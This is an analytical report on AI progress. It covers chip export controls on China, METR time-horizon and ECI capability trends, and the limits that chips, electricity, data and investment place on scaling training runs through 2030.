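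An elevenfold saving would offset a tenfold cut in chips. But this figure comes from a comparison with a single American model and leaves out the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek also published its methods, so developers with more chips could adopt them and restore the original ratio. Josephson notes that the most valuable of these methods work best at scale, which suggests that DeepSeek needed a fairly large cluster to benefit from them and that a tighter limit might have hurt it more. He concludes that hardware controls slow progress but probably don't halt it. DeepSeek's case is weaker evidence that controls slow progress than that they don't halt it, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

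The short lags of Chinese models, about three months by some counts in 2026, are weak evidence of how developers would fare under a limit they could not get around. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Some chips also reached China itself, as Huang conceded under oath on 1 December 2026, according to The Business Times.

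### The rules in December 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

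If that quota applied to all compute, it would fix K at 2, and with both sides growing 3.9-fold a year, the lag would be only six months. In practice, the quota covered older products such as Nvidia's H200, while American developers could also buy the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

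In November BIS moved to end the rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also:

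- requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies;
- gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence;
- formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

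Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, 750 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/190 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

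This threshold is stricter than a limit on spending, because cheaper chips don't raise it. A developer with no other compute would depend entirely on better algorithms. If those improved 2.8-fold a year, it would need about five years to match the effective compute of the Grok 4 run. Chinese developers do have other compute, including domestic chips. They might also rent smaller amounts from several separate data centres, but the rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, so it would be hard to combine them for one large training run.

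Congress may go further. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of Blackwell quality to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

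Of the three, the Match Act bears most directly on Huang's argument, because a protected market helps Huawei much less if its suppliers can't get the machines to make better chips. But lawmakers have already softened it. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the newer one would let them do so with American permission.

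## Whether model capability has grown exponentially

How far a restricted rival falls behind depends on how fast capability grows. Of the two best-known measures of capability, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

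p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file, including a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These values make β about 0.77, so the curve predicts 37% success on tasks of nearly ten hours.

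The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The human testers also lack an employee's background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A 50% success rate can include many tasks on which an agent always succeeds or always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

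### The series and its revisions

On METR's original tasks, models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
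|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the three models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. The new tasks made the later trend steeper, lowering the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raising GPT-5's from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

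On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. A METR post that month put the effect on recent models at up to 20%. The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5 fell from 5.3 hours in January to 4.9 hours.

That correction matters little compared with the uncertainty about the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to about 60 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its upper limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May,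 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

Even so, growth hadn't slowed by February 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, below the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. The result also surprised people who follow the data closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

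METR's measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the times are all too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor but the growth rate is unaffected, whereas an error that varies with task difficulty would change the growth rate. For example, if more skilled people tested the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

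METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. A single exponential fits the later data less well, because the doubling time since 2024 is less than half that since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning without spending much more in total. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

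On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

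### The straight line on the ECI

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single benchmark can only compare models of roughly similar ability, because much weaker ones all score near zero and much stronger ones all score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues therefore link many benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

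score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the scores depend only on differences between C and D, they set the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Epoch AI rescales the results to produce the ECI.

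The capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

It would be a mistake to conclude that capability itself grows linearly, because an exponential scale fits the same scores equally well. Let X = e^C be a model's strength and Y = e^D a benchmark's resistance. The formula then becomes

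score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores. On this scale the frontier grows 1.7-fold a year. Even that rate is arbitrary, since a different choice of unit for C would change it. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths in games are related in the same way.

To give the scale some meaning outside the benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. The best match, which explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, was

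time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, so a gain of 1.05 units multiplies the horizon by 48. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a similar rule of thumb, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 or 15 points a year, that horizon also doubles about every four months.

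The same growth in compute can produce both linear growth in the capability score and exponential growth in the horizon. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, and found that capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, this adds 0.27 units a year. They attribute the rest of the trend, about 0.30 units a year, to better algorithms. Inputs that grow by a constant factor add a constant amount to the capability score each year, and the horizon formula converts this into a horizon that also grows by a constant factor. The split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain, however. Estimates from the three families range from no gain in algorithmic efficiency to a 50-fold gain each year.

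The ECI's line also has a bend. When Ho and colleagues allowed one change of slope, the best fit put it in April 2024, when growth rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If the faster rate corresponds to 15 ECI points a year, the slower one was about 8. In simulated histories with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the bend alone would be weak evidence. But METR's original data suggested a similar change in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably caused the change, although the first of these came out a few months after the bend.

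### A possible second acceleration

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. On 5 November 2026, METR published findings from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If the whole frontier sped up this much and the link between the ECI and task length held, the time horizon's doubling time would roughly halve.

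Anthropic's models could improve faster than before without the frontier doing so. Naam argues that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The evidence also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which makes the competing explanations harder to check.

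OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. The difference could easily come from the choice of dates or benchmarks.

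### Exponential progress at exponential cost

The main argument against calling progress exponential is that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the resources used. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Thompson, Ge and Manso, in which the ratings of chess and Go programs rose with the logarithm of compute. Lohn makes a similar argument about language models in a report for CSET. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. He projected that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one 90%.

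These returns diminish sharply when measured in percentage points, but much less when measured as odds, or successes per failure. The odds are 3 at $100 million, 4 at $1 billion and 9 at $1 trillion, so each tenfold increase in cost raises them by about a third. Lohn also notes that record pass rates had already exceeded his projections because people had found better ways to use existing models, a source of gains that forecasts based on budgets alone leave out.

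Compute has diminishing returns even when capability is measured by time horizon. The two formulas from Ho and colleagues imply that the horizon rises with compute to the power 0.62, so doubling the horizon takes three times the compute. With the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, it takes 4.6 times. Exponential growth in task length has therefore required even faster growth in effective compute. This is a reason to doubt that the exponential growth can continue, but not that it happened.

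*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI progress will follow an S-shaped logistic curve and flatten at around the level of human knowledge, because compute, algorithms and data will all run short and real-world experiments take time. One commenter agrees about the shape but expects the curve to level off far above human ability.

Past growth says little about who is right. If a quantity x follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K, its growth rate is

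r × (1 − x/K)

where r is the growth rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it was at first, and at 10% it is 10% slower, which METR's noisy data couldn't reveal. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve for a similar reason: before growth slows, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

Sinha and colleagues showed that a slight improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, and Lohn adds that a relatively small improvement may unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. This answers the claim that progress in percentage points has become trivial, at least for work that involves long chains of steps. Neither point shows that AI is improving at real work as fast as it is at test tasks.

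### Reliability and real work

A model that fails half the time is of limited use unless someone checks its work, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. Metavert gives 80% horizons of 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold between these two models, while the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold. The 80% horizon then rose to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam. METR says the long-run trends at the two success levels are very similar. On METR's tasks, high reliability comes later, but there is no clear sign that it improves more slowly.

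METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that software can score all of them, none involves other agents and few penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and biased. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the growth isn't peculiar to its own tasks. But the horizons in those fields were very different, so the objections still apply to the level of capability METR measured.

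Naam argues that AI capability on real work is lower than benchmarks suggest and is also growing more slowly. Using company data, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the ECI implies. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, a given capability would arrive only about five doublings later, or 20 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

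Progress at the same company was much faster on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

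Both findings can be true if success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. If the pattern continues down to tasks of a few minutes, agents have improved a lot at completing long jobs some of the time and much less at completing short ones reliably. Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, which would affect the success rates even if the models stayed the same.

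None of this measures economic value directly. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. That is a lot for a company short of chips, although the question was hypothetical. A single survey can't show how fast the value is growing, and doubling the time horizon may not double what users will pay.

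### What holds in any unit

Changing the unit used to measure capability can turn a straight line into an exponential. As long as the new unit ranks the models in the same order, it doesn't change when the frontier passed a given level, so the time by which a follower lags stays the same.

A sudden change of pace also remains when capability is measured on a different scale. Suppose capability C rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, and let f(C) be another measure, where f is smooth and increasing. This measure rises at a rate of f′(C) × 0.352 just before the break and f′(C) × 0.689 just after. C has the same value at both moments, so f′(C) cancels and the ratio is still 1.95. If the break is real, the pace of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024 on the ECI, the time horizon and any other smooth rescaling.

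Whether capability growth gradually accelerates depends on the unit of measurement. The length of well-specified software tasks that models could complete grew roughly exponentially between 2019 and early 2026, but capability measured in ECI points did not. Nobody has yet published a long enough series of measurements to tell whether growth has been exponential in open-ended research and other work that needs judgment.

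The faster pace since 2024 has nearly doubled the gap in ECI points that a given lag produces. A developer four months behind used to trail by about 2.7 points and now trails by about 5.

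## How long chips, energy and data can support growth

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a training run the supplies of chips, electricity and data would each allow by 2030, and so how soon a shortage of any of them will limit training. In 2024, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

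| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The ranges are wide, but none rules out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

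So far, training compute has kept up with the forecast. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 by growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs needed to use about 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about five times as much. It is still the largest run that Epoch AI lists, but companies now disclose very little. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s and ran for 100 days at 40% of its top speed, the run used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with a forecast of about 5 × 10²⁶ for September 2026. The length and efficiency of the run are guesses, so this shows only that Astra was probably not far below the trend.

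### Making enough chips

A leading AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant joins the two. In 2024, packaging and HBM were scarcer than the capacity to make processors. Epoch AI estimates that H100 chips used only about 5% of that year's suitable production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Memory makers, by contrast, had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026. TSMC planned to expand its packaging by 60% a year. Epoch AI expected HBM output to double or triple in 2024, but much of the increase came from converting production of ordinary memory, which can't go on indefinitely.

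These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

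A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need chips that together do the work of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need the equivalent of about 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total at 15 million in January, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million by May. Capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in early 2028, well before the forecast requires it.

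Chips also improve. In the 2024 study, a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, and a watt supports twice as many every three. Because cost per operation falls faster than power per operation, a dollar's worth of chips draws about twice as much power after six years. This is one reason Epoch AI expected electricity to become the tighter limit.

### Moving data

Adding processors doesn't help if they spend their time waiting for data. Each chip has to fetch a model's parameters and intermediate results from memory, and the thousands of chips running a large model must also exchange results with each other.

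Training also has steps that can't happen in parallel. The model processes a batch of text, adjusts its parameters and only then starts the next batch. Within each batch, the layers of the model work one after another. Epoch AI estimated that a layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch on the chips of the time, even when all the chips are in one server. Larger models have more layers and need more text, so the minimum duration of a training run grows with its size. Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size each extra example in a batch improves the model very little. These delays would cap a nine-month run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

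Costs start to rise well before that. A separate Epoch AI paper, summarised by Longterm Wiki, found that training on current hardware becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. At fourfold growth, training runs are forecast to reach that size in 2029. Developers could still go further, but each extra operation would cost more unless networks and memory also improved.

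### Who controls the computing power

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI also reports that SpaceX, which now owns the rival developer xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

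OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Clawdbytes (2026), which summarises Epoch AI's analysis. With Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included, the top five developers probably used less than half.

Leading developers can still grow their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, its share rises from an eighth to a half in a little over three years. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their shares rapidly for a few years, but says continued scaling would then "require an economic transformation".

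Growth in followers' compute would slow earlier. If the three developers raised their joint share of the world's compute from 25% to 75% over three years, everyone else's compute would grow only 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. Spending is moving in that direction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

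A developer can't put all its chips into one training run. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of the power used for AI. If OpenAI could use a third of its chips for training at the end of 2025, it had about 570,000 H100-equivalents available. If that number grew fourfold a year, OpenAI would have the 20 million it needs for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by mid-2028.

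### Electricity

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with an installed capacity of 27 megawatts (MW). A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts (GW) with the same methods. But Epoch AI expected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that gain, and that training runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. For comparison, all the data centres in the United States used about 20 GW on average in 2024, and an aluminium smelter uses up to about 1 GW. According to Longterm Wiki, a later paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

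The 2024 study estimated that single sites of 2 to 5 GW would be feasible by 2030. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 GW and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, and it cost $35 billion. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million in January 2028. If chips become 28% more efficient each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, Hyperion would then need roughly 4 GW. That would put site power about two years ahead of the middle of the study's forecast range.

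The plans imply slower growth than before. If the record kept doubling every seven months from May 2026, it would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies can still expand sites or announce new ones, so the plans don't prove there is a limit, but power for a site planned for early 2028 has to be arranged well in advance.

Delays in getting electricity are a bigger obstacle to growth than its price. Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas plants, even with carbon capture, would add only about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips get cheaper. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, but a new plant waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines usually take about ten. New transformers can take up to two years to arrive. Data centres can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site.

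The companies that make turbines, transformers and switchgear could expand, but many of them lost money after earlier booms. Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that at their usual margins, a new factory pays off only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. A technology company that expects AI to repay its investment in a few years may therefore depend on suppliers who doubt that the demand will last.

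Construction has nevertheless been faster than Epoch AI forecast in 2024. It expected the capacity of all US data centres to rise from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW of that available for AI. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 60 GW of data centres under construction and projected that 50 GW would come online in 2027 alone. Even if only half of that is in the United States, 2027 would add 25 GW there, half the increase Epoch AI expected over six years. SemiAnalysis is less confident about 2028, and calls a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to the US buildout.

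A developer can also split one training run among several sites, and the distance between them is not the main problem. Each site processes part of a batch, and then the sites combine their updates. If a fibre-optic loop 11,000 km long connects them, light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates, which allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP of training if each batch has 60 million tokens.

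The capacity of the links between data centres matters more. Exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single current network switch takes about five seconds, which limits a training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding switches and fibres raises this limit at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the best-supplied company could combine about 8 GW of power across its sites. This helps a company like Google, which had data centres in 15 US states, much more than a follower with one site.

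### Text, synthetic data and practice tasks

The stock of human text also limits compute, because a larger model needs more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase parameters and training tokens in the same proportion. Compute is proportional to their product, so 30 times as much text supports 900 times as much compute.

In 2024, Epoch AI put the largest known training sets at about 15 trillion tokens and the indexed web at about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. Used once, all of that web text would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the largest runs would reach around 2029 or 2030 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Estimates of the available text range from 100 trillion tokens, counting only existing collections, to 3,000 trillion, counting private text too. Because the compute a run can use grows with the square of its data, 3,000 trillion tokens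 would support 36 times as much compute as 500 trillion, if developers could get access to the text and it was good enough to use.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training a model on it several times, although each repeat improves the model less than new text would. Images and video could add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's highest estimate, 20 quadrillion tokens, assumes that the stock of text and video doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it, and models train on the rest ten times. It is much less certain that training on more video makes a model better at language or programming.

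Developers who run short of text can use more compute to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI describes a model that generates training text for a successor trained with ten times as much compute. If the first model reasons step by step, its answers can be as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute, but they take ten times as much compute to produce. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training the successor, so the total doubles. With compute growing fourfold a year, that doubling delays a developer by only six months.

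A model that trains mostly on other models' mistakes may stagnate or get worse, and no amount of compute fixes this if nobody can tell good answers from bad ones. Training on model-generated data works best where a computer can check the result, such as in mathematics and programming. The same is true of reinforcement-learning environments, which give a model a task, somewhere to attempt it and a score. A developer can reuse a good environment many times, but needs new and harder tasks as the model masters the old ones.

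A small team has shown how to generate training data for programming cheaply. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes SERA, a method he and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI developed with 32 graphics processors at first and 96 later. They took working software, chose a function at random and told a model to find a bug downstream of it, even though there was none. The model usually found something else to improve, such as a missing check or poor documentation. They then wrote up its change as a bug report, had the model start again from that report, and compared the two versions. If enough lines matched, they kept the attempts as training data without running any tests.

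With 51 types of bug, a codebase of 1,000 functions yields 51,000 attempts. Generating 7,000 of them took one graphics processor 19 days. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on those 7,000 did as well on that codebase as the larger model that had produced them, and it did better when trained on more data. This is good evidence that practice data for code needn't run out soon. It doesn't show that the method can improve the most capable models, because the smaller model learned from a stronger general model and surpassed it only on code that the stronger model had never seen.

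Private data helps whoever holds it. A company that owns a large codebase can train a specialised model on it without giving the code to a leading developer. The leading developers have records from hundreds of millions of users, whose requests and corrections can reveal where a model fails. A follower can't scrape these records from the web, and a developer with few users can't produce them quickly. It is hard to judge from outside how much the records improve a model.

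### Financial and thermodynamic limits

New Carlisle's $35 billion cost is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost $1 trillion. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the cost falls to about $260 billion after four years. An earlier Epoch AI projection, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, is similar. It projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

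Investment has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI had projected. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can continue by borrowing or raising money from investors, who will eventually want returns. If spending on chips grew only 20% a year and price-performance kept improving at the same rate, the capacity bought each year would grow about 1.7-fold instead of the recent 2.5-fold.

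Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers growth on all the main trends feasible until 2030. It lists loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons growth could slow before then, and extensive automation of research as a reason it could depart from the trend.

Thermodynamic limits are much further away. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If one arithmetic operation erases about 1,000 bits, it needs at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 200,000 times as much. If energy efficiency improved by 28% a year, chips would take about 50 years to reach this minimum. The figure of 1,000 bits is a rough assumption, but a tenfold error would change the estimate by less than a decade.

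Energy supply would stop fourfold growth long before then. If each year compute grows fourfold and efficiency improves by 28%, the power needed for the largest training run triples annually. Starting from 6 GW in 2030, it would exceed the average output of the whole US electricity system, 477 GW in 2023, by about 2034. By about 2045 it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growth at this rate must therefore end within a few years of 2030 unless efficiency improves much faster, even though chips would still be far from any thermodynamic limit.

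### Are one or two years of scaling left?

Dettmers expects growth to end sooner. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that people treat computation as an abstract idea and ignore the hardware when they expect AI to keep improving until it can do everything humans can.

Dettmers starts with memory. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic more than for moving data, which still has to travel across the chip. Larger memories are slower because their contents are further from the processor. A manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second), but couldn't supply data fast enough to use that capacity. Dettmers also expects little from new model designs, because he considers the transformer close to the physical optimum for combining local calculation with information from further away.

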